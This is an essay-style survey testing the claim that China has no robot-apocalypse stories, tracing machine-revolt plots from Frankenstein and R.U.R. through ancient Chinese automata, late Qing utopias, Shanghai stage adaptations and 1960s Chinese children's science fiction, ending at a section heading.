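# Chinese science fiction and the claim that China has no robot-apocalypse stories

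## The claim that China has no stories of machines turning on their makers

The absence claim is the view that Chinese culture lacks stories in which machines turn on their makers. Commentators usually use it to explain why surveys find more optimism about artificial intelligence (AI) in China than in the United States. They argue that Western audiences grew up with *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator* and Chinese audiences did not, so AI alarms people less in China.

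In a machine-revolt story, something people made acts by its own decision against its makers or humanity. A robot apocalypse is a machine-revolt story in which humanity's survival or freedom is at stake. Many machine-revolt stories have much smaller stakes, including the one commentators cite most.

### The Western works behind the comparison

In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), the scientist Victor Frankenstein brings a creature to life and abandons it. The creature teaches itself to speak and read, horrifies the people it approaches, and kills several people Frankenstein loves. The historian Stephen Mihm, writing in the Taipei Times, points out that it is very different from Hollywood's monster. Shelley's creature is highly intelligent, and it turns on its maker after people see it only as a monster. Because it is made of flesh rather than machinery and takes revenge on one family,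 the novel is a machine-revolt story only in the broad sense and is not a robot apocalypse.

The Czech playwright Karel Čapek introduced the word "robot" in his play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which a company mass-produces artificial workers who come to think themselves superior and kill off humanity. Čapek described the play as a modern version of the golem legend, the Jewish tale of a clay figure brought to life through incantations. Mihm found an earlier version of the plot in twin novels from the late 1880s by the British author Reginald Colebrooke Reade, in which a railway locomotive becomes sentient and enlists all other machines in a war that nearly wipes out humanity.

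The picture most commentators now have in mind comes from *The Terminator* (1984). In the film, an American defence computer called Skynet becomes conscious, judges humans to be a threat and starts a war to exterminate them. It then sends a humanoid killer back in time to murder the mother of the future resistance leader.

The American writer Isaac Asimov criticized the fear that created beings will turn on their creators, which he called the Frankenstein complex. He gave his own robots built-in laws that forbade them to harm people, and wanted to imagine a world in which machines remained servants. According to Mihm, most of his colleagues took the opposite approach. Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965), for instance, takes place long after a holy war against thinking machines. Still, Asimov is about as central to Western science fiction as anyone, and people who contrast a fearful West with a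 calm China tend to leave him out.

### How commentators put it

Selina Xu, who leads research on China and AI policy for Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, contrasted Chinese and American stories about technology in *The People’s Republic of Techno-Optimists*, a 2026 essay in The Ideas Letter that openDemocracy also published in edited form as *Understanding China’s pragmatic AI optimism*. She starts with Liang Qichao's unfinished 1902 novel *The Future of New China*, in which foreign heads of state gather in a prosperous Nanjing in 2062. She follows the same dream of national strength through later novels and an internet epic to the recent films based on Liu Cixin's fiction, which she reads as venerating science, vast engineering and organised effort. She calls all of this "utterly unlike the stories of Promethean urge and dystopian doom" in American culture. Her American examples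 are *The Terminator*, the last two *Mission: Impossible* films, which feature a rogue AI, and the romance *Her*. She names as their forerunners *Frankenstein* and Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), a novel about a country that has abolished its machines.

Xu is comparing dominant themes and does not claim that no Chinese author has told a machine-revolt story. But her comparison is uneven, because she sets novels about a nation's future beside films about machines. A closer American match for Liang would be Edward Bellamy's *Looking Backward* (1888), which imagines a contented and prosperous Boston in the year 2000. *The Terminator* would be better compared with a Chinese story about a robot. *Her* also fits poorly on the list, since its operating system leaves the man who loves it and does him no violence. Xu's essay gives fiction less weight as an explanation than memories of poverty and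 of defeat by better-armed foreign powers in the nineteenth century.

Jan Krikke, a former Japan correspondent, focuses on the Western half of the contrast. His Asia Times article *AGI dread owes more to sci-fi than real machine learning* traces the fear of artificial general intelligence (AGI, a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities) to the science fiction of the 1980s, and says that people in Asia usually regard the same technologies as tools. In 2023 he had made a stronger claim in Asia Times, that fear of AI was "virtually absent in Asia". A later article there, about an open letter against superintelligence, said only that China showed a "comparative lack of alarm". None of the three articles discusses a single Chinese story. Krikke offers a theory about the source of Western fear and an impression of Asia, and leaves readers to infer that China has no stories of machines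 turning on their makers.

A milder form of the claim accepts that China has stories about intelligent machines but denies that they express dread. According to Noema's *The Ancient Imagination Behind China’s AI Ambition*, tales of intelligent robots and tools that work by themselves were common throughout ancient China, and they express a farming society's wish for more hands in the fields. Old North Whale Review's *Why the West Fears AI and China Doesn’t* raises the question all these writers are trying to answer, why AI in China "never triggers a deeper fear beyond unemployment".

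Some look for the answer in philosophy. Krikke cites a Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist sense that intelligence is continuous with nature. Bing Song of the Berggruen Institute China Center cites Daoist and Buddhist ideas of living among beings more powerful than humans. However, an excerpt in Big Think from the 2025 collection *Machine Decision Is Not Final* notes that the *Zhuangzi*, a founding Daoist text, warns against "clever machines".

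### The earlier contrast with Japan

People contrasted the West with Japan in this way before they contrasted it with China. In 2016 the anthropologist Genevieve Bell, in remarks quoted by The Paris Review, said that Western culture, unlike others, is anxious about what happens when humans try to bring something to life. Her most obvious example was the Japanese robotic tradition, in which people imagine a far wider role for robots.

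*AI Imaginaries in Asia* (Schneider and Yu, 2025) summarises Victor Marquet-Saget's study of five Japanese animated works, from *Astroboy* (1980) to *Pluto* (2023), which found that anime often balances a Frankenstein complex with friendlier AI characters. Five hand-picked titles cannot show how common either kind of story is, but they do contradict the idea that Japanese authors imagine only helpful robots. They also give some reason for caution about the same idea when it is applied to China.

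In *Uncanny Valets*, the historian of science Amanda Rees notes that China, Japan and South Korea are usually grouped together as places that welcome intelligent machines. She asks whether the difference from the West lies less in attitudes to machines than in what people from different cultures assume about each other. Europeans, she writes, first met automata as marvels from the East. Around 807 the caliph of Baghdad sent Charlemagne a water clock with moving knights, and William of Rubruck later described a trumpet-playing angel at the Mongol capital. Rees also argues that the Western fear of automation draws on a stereotype of the East as a place where central planning crushes the individual. If she is right, someone in London or New York who remarks that Asians are at ease with robots may be repeating a very old association rather than reporting an observation. Rees also offers a counterexample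 from Japan, where the roboticist Masahiro Mori first described the "uncanny valley", the unease that a nearly human object provokes.

The stereotype appears in the Hollywood film *The Creator* (2023), in which, Schneider and Yu note, a technophobic West bombs an AI-friendly "New Asia". They place the film in a long line of American and European fantasies that cast Asia as the exotic home of future technology.

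This objection weakens the claim that China has no such stories, but does not refute it. A stereotype can be accurate, and Rees does not check this one against Chinese books or films. People with ties to China also draw the contrast. Xu remembers watching Chinese state television as a child, and Bing Song runs a centre at Peking University. But people inside China may have their own reasons to favour it. The Big Think excerpt warns that talk of a natural sympathy between AI and Chinese tradition "can easily serve national business interests".

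The claim may also reflect a gap in the research. The Berggruen Institute's *AI Narratives* records a 2020 workshop at which Kanta Dihal, who led a University of Cambridge project on AI narratives around the world, explained that much of the research on portrayals of AI had concentrated on the Western tradition and on English-language sources. Anyone relying on that research would come across few Chinese stories of machine revolts, however many existed.

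### Four plots that pass for one another

Counting machine-revolt stories requires a definition of what qualifies. People confuse four plots, and only rebellion meets the definition.

A machine rebels when it forms its own purpose, against its makers' wishes, and acts on it. Skynet and Čapek's robots both do this.

A machine can also do great harm while following the goal it already has. In Goethe's poem about the sorcerer's apprentice, the enchanted broom floods the house because the apprentice told it to fetch water and does not know how to make it stop. Mihm lists the tale among the forerunners of stories about rebellious helpers, but the broom obeys throughout. In the film *WarGames* (1983), a teenager unknowingly starts a war game on a military computer, which goes on playing to win with real missiles. Krikke reasonably presents the film as a source of the fear that machines will destroy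 civilisation by pursuing an objective too literally, but he gets the ending wrong. He says the computer concludes that annihilation is the winning move. In the film, it works out that nobody can win and calls off the attack.

Machines may replace people without hurting anyone. Butler described this in his essay *Darwin Among the Machines*, four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. He wrote that people are creating their own successors through their daily efforts to build better machines, and will eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

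Finally, people may use machines as weapons against other people. The American suicide drones in *The Creator* are an example, since a human chose the target. Catherine Thorbecke writes in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that Beijing's nightmare is similar: AI will help humans tear society apart before any rogue system does.

Real works don't always fit these distinctions neatly. In *R.U.R.*, governments use robots as soldiers and human births dry up while robots do all the work, before the robots rebel. *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) is even harder to classify. An American defence computer joins forces with its Soviet counterpart and threatens nuclear strikes unless the two rule the world. This looks like rebellion, but Colossus says it is only preventing war, as its builders intended. A sensible rule is to count a work if the machine decides for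 itself to turn on people at any point. By that rule *R.U.R.* counts and the broom does not, while readers can reasonably disagree about Colossus. Applying the same rule to Chinese and Western works matters more. Otherwise, critics of the absence claim can pad a Chinese list with stories about weapons, and its defenders can credit the West with *WarGames*.

### Four versions of the claim, and what would refute them

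The absence claim is really four claims, and a writer can slide from one to another within a paragraph:

- Existence: there are no Chinese machine-revolt stories.
- Rarity: there are some, but they are rarer in China than in the West.
- Familiarity: whatever authors have written, fewer people in China know such stories.
- Cause: the lack of such stories explains why people in China fear AI less.

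A single story is enough to refute the claim that China has no stories at all of machines turning on their makers. The story must be by a Chinese author, for Chinese readers, and clearly show an artefact turning on its makers by its own decision, but it need not be famous or good. Because the claim is so easy to refute, refuting it settles little, and neither Xu nor Krikke explicitly makes it.

The claim that machine-revolt stories are rarer in China than in the West is about proportions, so a list of titles cannot settle it, however long. If one country published 1,000 robot stories, including 50 about machine revolts, and another published 100, including 5 about revolts, the first would have ten times as many revolt stories but the same proportion. Refuting the claim would take a sample of stories from comparable magazines or publishers in the same years, sorted by the same rule, in which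 machine revolts make up at least as large a share of the Chinese stories as of the Western ones. A low count from a period when Chinese authors published little science fiction of any kind would not support the claim.

The familiarity version is about what audiences know, so imported stories matter as much as Chinese ones. A viewer in Chengdu can know *The Terminator* well even though it isn't a Chinese film. Box-office figures, sales and surveys of which titles people recognise could count as evidence against this version if they showed that Chinese audiences know machine-revolt stories about as well as Western audiences do. The remark in the Big Think excerpt that American technoculture still "reigns supreme in the popular imagination" gives some reason to expect this.

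Most commentators care about the causal version, which depends far more on whether Chinese people know such stories than on whether the stories exist or how rare they are, because a story can frighten only people who know it. A forgotten Chinese robot rebellion from some old magazine would therefore refute the existence version but not the causal one. A large Chinese audience for Hollywood's robot apocalypses would weaken the causal version even if Chinese authors had never written one. More direct evidence against it would be an experiment in which people who read or watch a machine revolt become no more afraid of AI than people who do not, or a survey in which Chinese fans of such stories are as relaxed about AI as other Chinese people.

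Even a solid correlation between fewer stories and less fear would not show that the lack of stories reduces fear. Qian (2026), in *Boarding China's Last Bus*, attributes Chinese enthusiasm for AI to the mass layoffs of the 1990s, which taught people that only one response to disruption was permissible. She adds that optimism and fear "can look identical from the outside". If so, some of the apparent calm that the missing stories are supposed to explain may be fear. Causation could also run the other way, with an unworried public giving authors little reason to write about murderous machines.

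It also matters whether the fear is the public's or the elite's. Novels and films contribute to what scholars call a popular imaginary, the stock of images and plots through which a public pictures a technology's future. Elite risk perception, meaning how officials, leading scientists and company heads judge the likelihood and gravity of a danger, may have quite different sources, such as technical papers, security briefings or the behaviour of rival governments. A minister who has never seen *The Terminator* can still worry about a loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, and watching the film may not persuade a minister to take that risk seriously.

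## Automata and early science fiction in China before 1949

The best-known artificial person in early Chinese literature appears in a tale in the *Liezi*, a Daoist book that tradition credits to the philosopher Lie Yukou in the fifth century BCE. Compilers finished the book around the fourth century CE, and scholars are unsure how much of its material is older. *Peculiar Devices* (Sun, 2025), a history of Chinese automata in the magazine The World of Chinese, reports that many people now regard the tale as ancient China's earliest work of science fiction. If it is a machine-revolt story, China had one more than a thousand years before *Frankenstein*.

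### Yan Shi's automaton

*Liezi, Book 5*, in Lionel Giles's English translation (1912), tells of a craftsman named Yan Shi who presents King Mu of Zhou with a man he says he made. The king, a half-legendary ruler of the tenth century BCE, meets Yan Shi while returning from a tour of the west. Yan Shi offers to show him a piece of finished work, and when he brings the man the next day, the king asks who he is.

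The figure walks briskly, moving its head up and down. When Yan Shi touches its chin it sings in tune, and when he touches its hand it dances in time. The king, watching with his favourite concubine and the other women of his harem, can hardly believe it isn't alive. Near the end of the performance, the figure winks at the women and makes advances to them. Enraged, the king is about to have Yan Shi killed. The terrified craftsman pulls the figure apart to prove that it is only leather, wood, glue and paint.

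The king examines the pieces and finds a complete set of artificial organs, along with bones, muscles, skin and teeth. The figure looks the same as before once it is put back together. When the king removes its heart, it cannot speak. Without its liver it cannot see, and without its kidneys it cannot walk. Delighted, he wonders whether human skill can equal the Creator's, and he takes Yan Shi and the automaton home. The story ends with two famous inventors hearing of the figure and no longer boasting about their own ladder and kite.

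The case for calling this a revolt rests on the figure's wink. Nobody in the tale asks for the wink, which insults the king and nearly gets the maker killed. Sun suggests that the figure might even have human emotions. If so, it has acted on a desire that its maker never meant to give it.

Lo Shih-lung, a theatre historian, takes the opposite view in *摩登的末世感* ("A Modern Sense of the End Times"), a study of robots on the Shanghai stage. He argues that the figure has no real feelings and that its glances merely display the craftsman's skill. Giles's wording allows this reading, since the automaton performs any number of movements at its owner's whim, and the wink could have been one of them. The ending also fits Lo's reading better, because the king is angry with Yan Shi and wants to keep the automaton once he understands what it is.

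Even if the automaton winked of its own accord, the tale is not a machine-revolt story. The automaton attacks nobody and does not resist when the king takes out its heart. Its flirting is disobedient at most, and the danger to Yan Shi comes from the king's jealousy.

Lo also states that the tale drew on a Buddhist scripture. *Oneself as Another*, a study of mechanical men in Buddhist literature, translates a close parallel from a collection that the monk Dharmarakṣa put into Chinese in the late third century. A prince skilled in crafts arrives at a foreign court with a wooden dancer, which he introduces as his son. The dancer performs beautifully and then gazes at the queen, and the king orders the dancer beheaded. Weeping, the prince begs for the life of his only son. When that fails, he asks to do the killing himself and pulls a wedge from the dancer's shoulder, and the figure falls apart.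 The astonished king asks why he had been angry with a pile of logs, and rewards the prince with gold.

Buddhist teachers used such figures to explain that a person has no inner self in charge. In one scripture quoted in the same study, a wooden man moves without any thought of pleasing the audience. The king's mistake, then, is to see intention in a wooden figure. Stories of robot rebellion usually involve the reverse mistake, in which people treat something as a mere machine after it has begun to have purposes of its own. The *Liezi* does not draw the Buddhist lesson from its automaton, but the parallel makes it harder to read the wink as the first sign of a will. It also makes Yan Shi's figure an awkward symbol of a purely Chinese robot tradition.

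### Servants, a runaway carriage and spirits

A later collection of anecdotes by Zhang Zhuo, who died around 730, describes a wooden monk that held out a bowl and called for alms whenever the bowl filled with coins. According to Sun, people were so eager to hear it speak that its inventor, Yang Wulian, earned thousands in a day. The same book describes wooden figures that poured wine for a magistrate's guests, and sang and played music to anyone who had not finished his drink. In the *Taiping guangji*, a large collection published in 978, the technician Ma Daifeng builds a mechanical maid who does household chores. Some automata really existed. An astronomical clock tower that Su Song and Han Gonglian designed under the Song dynasty had 162 moving figures, which announced the time with bells, gongs and drums.

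Noema's explanation, that a farming people wanted more labor, fits the "wooden ox" of the general Zhuge Liang, which hauled grain for an army. Sun adds that engineers since the tenth century have generally taken the ox to be a wheelbarrow. The explanation doesn't fit a begging monk, a set of wine-pourers or Yan Shi's singer, because these were entertainments, and much of their appeal was how nearly they passed for people.

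A more dangerous machine appears in an older tale, from the first century CE, in which a wooden carriage with wooden horses and a wooden driver runs away with its inventor's mother. The carriage is more like the sorcerer's apprentice's broom than a rebellious robot, since a vehicle can run away without deciding to. Strange History's *Ancient Chinese Automata* (2014), a blog post, nonetheless asks whether it was "the first cylon", after the robots that rebel against humanity in the television series *Battlestar Galactica*.

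When early writers put artificial figures to hostile use, a human directed them. In the ninth century, Xie Guan wrote a rhapsody about the Han dynasty using a wooden woman to lift a siege. In a Buddhist legend quoted in *Oneself as Another*, an ally of the Indian prince Aśoka puts an image of Aśoka on an artificial elephant to lure a rival into a ditch of burning charcoal.

Some ancient Chinese thinkers were nonetheless wary of machines. The *Tao Te Ching* warns that sharp tools bring a nation chaos. The *Book of Rites*, a Confucian classic, prescribes death for people who confuse the masses with "bizarre skills, and peculiar devices". The Daoist thinker Zhuangzi objected even to a simple device for drawing water from a well, arguing that contrivances lead to a "scheming mind". Zhang Baichun, a historian of Chinese technology, told the Berggruen Institute's 2020 workshop that such disapproval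 did little to slow invention. Still, these thinkers feared what clever devices do to the people who make and use them, and to the order of the state, rather than what a device might decide to do. King Mu reacts in much the same way when he turns on the craftsman.

At the same workshop, the philosopher Gai Fei traced present-day attitudes to a more reassuring source, arguing that Chinese mythology often presents supernatural beings as benign, while Western thought often makes them frightening. According to the workshop's report, even tools can acquire spiritual status in Chinese thought, so people can see artificial beings as partners rather than slaves. This account leaves out a great deal, including the many demons who want to eat the hero of *Journey to the West*, one of the most popular novels in Chinese. Tales of haunted objects are also only a loose parallel for intelligent machines,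 whether friendly or hostile. An old tool in these tales usually becomes a spirit through age, not because someone designed it to think, so a harmful one is more like a ghost than Skynet.

### Frankenstein as a figure for China

*Frankenstein* reached Chinese political writing in the late 1890s through Liang Qichao, the reformer who later wrote *The Future of New China*. According to Sixth Tone's *How Liang Qichao Rewrote China’s Future* (2023), he and his teacher Kang Youwei began to press for modernisation in 1895, after Japan defeated China in war. Three years later they helped start the Hundred Days' Reform, and a conservative coup drove them into exile.

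In a speech to the Society to Protect the Nation, a reform association, Liang compared China to Frankenstein's monster and combined this with the image of China as a sleeping lion. Both were huge bodies that lay still for the moment and might frighten the world once they woke. The monster had come to stand in English for an invention out of control, but Liang used it to represent national strength, so his reformist listeners had good reason to want it to wake.

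The image of China as a sleeping lion outlasted its association with Shelley's monster. In Paris in 2014, Xi Jinping recalled a remark attributed to Napoleon, that the world would tremble when the sleeping lion awoke. Xi said China had now woken as a peaceful, amiable and civilised lion. Educated Chinese knew the name Frankenstein before 1900, so commentators who write that China has no Frankenstein are wrong about the name, though they are closer to right about the fear attached to it.

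### Machines in late Qing utopias

Science fiction came to China from abroad in the last years of the Qing dynasty, which fell in 1911. Nathaniel Isaacson, a scholar of Chinese literature, explains that many intellectuals saw importing science and science fiction as a matter of national survival. They understood evolution mainly as a struggle in which the fittest races lived and the others died out. Butler had applied Darwin's theory to machines, but Chinese readers of the 1890s, with foreign gunboats in their rivers, were more concerned that their own people might die out.

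Sixth Tone and Noema both treat Liang's 1902 novel as the first Chinese science fiction. Wu (2013), in *Great Wall Planet*, an introduction to a special issue of the journal Science Fiction Studies, gives that place to two slightly later works, *Tales of the Moon Colony* (1904–05) and *A Tale of New Mr. Braggadocio* (1905). The technology in these novels mostly helps the nation, by building a Confucian republic or defeating enemies with aircraft, though in one case it separates a man's soul from his body. Wu sees a lasting difference between Western science fiction, which concentrates on what technology gives and takes away, and Chinese science fiction, which concentrates more on whether Chinese culture will decline or revive. Authors preoccupied with China's survival had less use for plots in which the threat comes from a machine, so this difference in emphasis supports the weaker claim,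 that Chinese robot-apocalypse stories are rare, better than checking whether robots are missing from the fiction does.

Robots appeared in early Chinese science fiction as servants. Craig Smith's essay *Techno-Utopias and Robots in China's Past Futures*, published by the Made in China Journal, describes Wu Jianren's *The New Story of the Stone*, which a newspaper serialised in 1905 and 1906. In Wu's story, the hero of the classic novel *Dream of the Red Chamber* visits a technological utopia, where a talking automaton in the form of a boy immediately serves him tea. An emperor named Eastern Civilisation rules the utopia.

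Kang Youwei gave machines a larger role in his *Book of Great Unity*, which he probably finished in 1902. He let few people read it, and the complete text came out only in 1935, eight years after his death. Kang imagined a world without nations, classes or private property, where nobody would be a slave or servant because machines "shaped like birds and beasts" would do the work. People would order meals by telephone, and a laid table might rise through the floor from the kitchen below. Trained monkeys and parrots would help too, as long as they did not suffer. Kang believed that animals share in *ren*, or humaneness, but that mechanical creatures lack it and so cannot suffer. Unlike Shelley's creature, his machines could have no grievance, and he does not discuss whether they might rebel.

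He did think machines caused harm in his own time. He wrote that conflict between workers and owners had grown "because of machines being used to make things", and that only an end to private ownership would stop the spread of machines from adding to human suffering. Smith finds the same worry in the Shanghai press. In 1897 the newspaper *Sin Wan Pao* reported that new machinery for a wharf in Hangzhou would cut labour costs and therefore incomes, and mentioned "a fear that this will anger all the workers". Other reports described machines injuring workers and children.

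Smith translates the headline of the wharf article as "Rise of the Machines" and notes that a *Terminator* film later had the same title. The resemblance comes from the translation. The Chinese phrase, *jiqi shengxing*, means something closer to "machines come into wide use", and the writer expected the dockers to rise up. The fear that machines would replace workers was real, and commentators who trace Chinese calm about machines to a long tradition of techno-optimism rarely mention it. But it differs from Asimov's Frankenstein complex, and it would be a mistake to quote the headline as an early Chinese robot scare.

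Writers were also curious about artificial people. Jia Liyuan's chapter in *Chinese Science Fiction* (Song, Isaacson and Li, 2024) treats intelligent humanoid machines in late Qing literature as images of how body and mind might be remade. In 1906 Bao Tianxiao and Lu Xun, who would become the most celebrated Chinese writer of the century, each published a translation called "The Art of Creating Humanity". The comic writer Xu Zhuodai published a story called "Man-made Humans" in 1923.

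### R.U.R. in China

Čapek's *R.U.R.* premiered in 1921 and had been translated into Japanese by 1923. Bruna (2020), in *On the Reception of the Czech Literature in Modern Japan*, counts it among the three Czech works of the period that deserve most attention there. Lo could not find a complete Chinese translation from the first half of the twentieth century. A publisher in Hunan has recently released a new edition, which the Czech Ministry of Foreign Affairs described as unabridged and translated directly from the Czech.

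In 1924, Zheng Zhenduo and Shen Yanbing, later famous as the novelist Mao Dun, summarized *R.U.R.* for Chinese readers in the magazine *Short Story Monthly*. They called it a satire and told the plot in a few lines. A factory makes robots that can work like people but cannot reproduce. Real people become useless and gradually die out, and the robots inherit the earth. Then a male and a female robot discover joy and sorrow, and a new humanity begins. Lo detects no obvious unease about the future in the summary. One reason may be that Shen and Zheng left out the rebellion and the killing, which turned a story about robots revolting into one about robots replacing people.

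In 1926 a Beijing pictorial printed photographs of stage sets for *R.U.R.*, including one from a production by students at Stanford University, and presented Čapek as an expressionist. When a magazine published two of his shorter pieces in 1941, the translator described him as a delightful humorist and listed *R.U.R.* only by its English title. Readers would probably not have guessed from this that the play ends with the extermination of humanity.

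Meanwhile the press treated robots largely as marvels. In 1920 the *Eastern Miscellany* described an American automaton named Isis that could play 64 tunes on a lute and do everything a person could except talk. In May 1933 a popular pictorial showed "the robot of 1950", which it said would walk, converse and smoke. But that summer the Shanghai tabloid *Crystal* printed an article on the future of robots and, four days later, a piece by Zhou Yueran entitled "The Dangerous Robot". In July 1937 a Shanghai theatre added an electric robot to its martial-arts spectacle *The Burning of the Red Lotus Temple*, and advertised it as having fire in its belly and killing people everywhere. Lo thinks the robot probably had no mind of its own and served as an instrument of slaughter, much like a stage monster, in which case the show did not depict a robot rebelling.

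The Kugan troupe staged the robot rebellion of *R.U.R.* in wartime Shanghai on 25 February 1944, when it opened *Robot*, an adaptation by the actor Shi Hui and two co-writers. The troupe needed a hit after losing money in Beijing. It advertised "the new world five hundred years from now", called the show utterly terrifying and barred small children. The first three performances sold out.

The reviews Lo has collected express little fear. Several critics praised the lighting and the moving curves of the set. Others complained that the costumes looked like paper, and one suspected that two of the robots were cardboard cut-outs. A reviewer for the newspaper *Shenbao* described the robots' uprising, in which the factory's accountant tries to buy his life as humanity nears extinction, but took it as a satire on human greed. The audience burst into applause when the young robot couple floated up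 to heaven in the last scene, and another paper's critic concluded that love makes humanity immortal.

Theatregoers in Shanghai could watch robots wipe out humankind forty years before *The Terminator*. This counts against any version of the familiarity claim that covers the years before 1949, although one production in one city does not make a plot widely known. It is weaker evidence against the existence claim, because Chinese authors adapted the play for a Chinese audience but the revolt was Čapek's. The critics responded to the robot apocalypse with thoughts about selfishness, love and poor costumes. Their reviews also bear on the causal claim, though they are only a handful of professional opinions.

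### Selective use of the record

Commentators who cite this history tend to mention little besides the story of Yan Shi, and some alter it. In Noema's version, the king is "angry and fearful" and orders the robot dismantled. In Giles's translation, the king shows no fear and gives no such order, and Yan Shi takes the figure apart himself to save his life. Noema also leaves out the king's delight at the end. These small changes turn a story about marvellous workmanship into one about a ruler who has a threatening machine destroyed. A critic of the claim that China has no robot-apocalypse stories could quote Noema's version in good faith as an ancient Chinese story about fear of robots.

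Xinmin Weekly (2025), a Shanghai magazine, uses the tale in the opposite way, saying that science fiction of this kind later vanished in China and flourished in the modern West, then turning directly to *R.U.R.* Here a Chinese source makes the rarity claim, but the claim is historically wrong. Wu Jianren wrote science fiction of this kind, with an automaton that serves tea, and at least one other author of his time also wrote about an automaton. Wu Yan adds that scholars long assumed Chinese authors wrote very little science fiction under the Republic (1912–1949), but recent research has found a great many works and continues to find more.

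None of the works these historians and commentators discuss by Chinese authors before 1949 clearly has a machine turning on its makers. The existence claim therefore still stands for this period, at least until someone rediscovers a counterexample. The rarity claim gets much less support, because none of these historians and commentators counts the Republican stories by plot.

Using any of this material to explain attitudes today is also problematic. Song and colleagues describe the history of Chinese science fiction as full of gaps, some so long that later writers owed little to earlier ones. Each generation had to invent its own tradition, usually from foreign models. Writers who took up robots after 1949 drew on Soviet models rather than on Kang's mechanical birds or Shi Hui's cardboard rebels.

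## Robots in socialist and early reform-era fiction, 1949 to 1983

After 1949, Chinese publishers made science fiction a branch of science popularisation (*kepu*), the state's programme of teaching science to the public, and aimed it mainly at children. The genre took a new name, "science-fantasy fiction", a literal translation of the Russian term. Kunze explains in *Displaced Fantasy*, a study of pulp science fiction from around 1980, that the genre belonged to a wider Soviet category of writing meant to spread scientific knowledge.

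Zhan Ling (2014), in *1980年代前期中國科幻小說的轉型* ("The Transformation of Chinese Science Fiction in the Early 1980s"), connects this arrangement with the slogan "march towards science", which Premier Zhou Enlai gave the country in 1956. Stories had to teach children facts because children would one day build socialism. In many of them a child asks questions and an expert answers. Some authors disliked the format. Xiao Jianheng, one of the best-known writers of the period, later complained that simple facts became indigestible lumps when authors put them into fiction. Tong Enzheng, a scientist who also wrote fiction, finished "Death Ray on a Coral Island", a thriller for adults, in 1962, but it did not appear until 1978. Meanwhile he published children's stories, including "The Missing Robot".

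These rules explain much about how writers portrayed robots. Zheng Wenguang, another leading author, wrote in 1956 that fantasy should imagine a near future based on results scientists had already achieved, and should inspire young readers to take up science. A story about a robot exterminating humanity would meet neither requirement, so writers had reason to choose helpful robots, which could meet both.

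### Cybernetics for children

Several stories of the early 1960s drew on cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded in the 1940s. Its central idea is feedback, in which a system measures the result of its action, compares it with its goal and corrects the difference. A thermostat does this, as does a hand reaching for a cup. In 1943 Wiener and two colleagues argued that the same terms could describe organisms and machines, which readily raises the question of whether a machine can think.

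Zhang's *Integrating Humans with Machines* shows that Chinese translators steered away from that question. A Soviet philosophical dictionary published in Chinese in 1955 criticized cybernetics and called it "brain mechanism theory". When a journal's editors wanted to print a more favorable Soviet article, they consulted the party theorist Gong Yuzhi and chose *kongzhi lun*, "the theory of control", a name that suggested automated factories and didn't mention the brain.

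The fiction is practical in the same way. In "Brain Broadcasting Station", which Cai Jingfeng and Zhao Shizhou published in a children's newspaper in February 1963, a downpour catches two boys collecting ore on a mountain. One of them puts on a steel helmet with a metal rod at the back, calms his mind and sends a call for help by thought. Elsewhere in the story, a boy finds a metal hand writing in his father's empty office. His father is controlling it by thought from another room, and the sentence it writes praises bio-electricity as a method of automation. Zhang suggests that the idea for the hand came from a Soviet artificial hand that was demonstrated in Brussels in 1958 and described in *People's Daily*.

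Other inventions in these stories also serve production. In Xiao Jianheng's "The Story of an Iron Nose" (1964), a device that lets living things smell radio waves helps people catch fish, drive off pests and pollinate crops. Zhang contrasts this with "New Mr. Braggadocio", a 1905 tale whose hero discovers "brain electricity". His discovery makes coal mining and other industries redundant, throws many people out of work and forces him to flee to his home town. A Chinese author could imagine much the same technology as a social disaster in 1905, while stories from the early 1960s showed only its benefits. The people who commissioned and printed science fiction had changed between the two periods, though China's ancient texts were still part of its culture.

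Xiao's "A Strange Robot Dog", in a 1963 collection from a children's publisher, is about a machine that learns. A boy named Xiao Fan receives a toy dog, Kaman, from his uncle, a biophysicist. Kaman grows attached to its owners and leads lost children home. When someone asks it to fetch a hat, it finds a shortcut after one attempt. Xiao Fan begins to wonder whether it is a real dog, so his uncle takes him to a laboratory full of iron-skinned animals. Scientists explain that Kaman has an electronic computer in its head and improves itself through experience. The uncle credits cybernetics, but insists that "machines are still machines" and cannot match human or animal bodies.

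In Liu Xingshi's "The Rural Doctor", also from 1963, a commune's robot doctor examines patients and prescribes medicine on its own, but it gets complicated cases wrong and the villagers complain. The solution is to attach a television so that human doctors can make the diagnosis from a distance. By the end, the villagers are so fond of the machine that the narrator doubts they would exchange it for a living doctor. The robot can do harm, but only because it is too simple, and human supervision corrects this.

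### A Soviet machine revolt in a Chinese magazine

The uncle's verdict on Kaman agreed with official philosophy. Marxist writers held that thought grows out of human labour and social relations, so a machine could not think. Soviet scholars disagreed about this at a conference in Moscow in June 1962, where mathematicians and engineers tended to believe that machines could think. Mao Zedong took a side in December 1963, when he commented on a report about the Soviet debate and labelled as "reconciliationists" those who doubted that machines could think but wanted more research on the symbiosis of humans and machines. In 1965 a Peking University mathematician cited Mao in *People's Daily* to argue that electronic systems and human thought differ in kind. Under this view, a story about a machine revolt was theoretically wrong as well as gloomy, because a machine needs a will of its own to rebel.

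One such story had already reached Chinese readers in 1963, when the magazine *Science Pictorial* serialised "Siema", by the Soviet author Anatoly Dneprov, in its first three issues of the year. A scientist builds Siema, a robot that can work with very little human help. As it takes in more information and improves its senses, it becomes conscious of itself and begins to observe its maker. Eventually it tries to dissect him alive to study a more advanced nervous system.

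This is clearly a machine-revolt story. Dneprov was Soviet, so it does not disprove the claim that China has no robot-apocalypse stories, but it shows that ordinary Chinese readers had access to the plot in the 1960s.

In 1966, at the start of the Cultural Revolution, *Science Pictorial*'s editors denounced their own magazine for printing the story. They called the ideas that machines are superior to humans and will dominate them "reactionary" and "anti-scientific". In a letter published in a philosophy journal, a reader described the plot as "a capitalist thing with the coat of science popularization".

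Zhang finds little sign that these critics feared machines. They were offended by the idea that a machine could think at all. Their anger is therefore poor evidence of a hidden Chinese dread of robots, but it gave editors a strong reason not to print another story like "Siema". The critics' objection came from Marx and Mao, whom commentators seldom mention when they trace Chinese calm about AI to Confucius and the Daoists.

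### From obedient servants to moral problems

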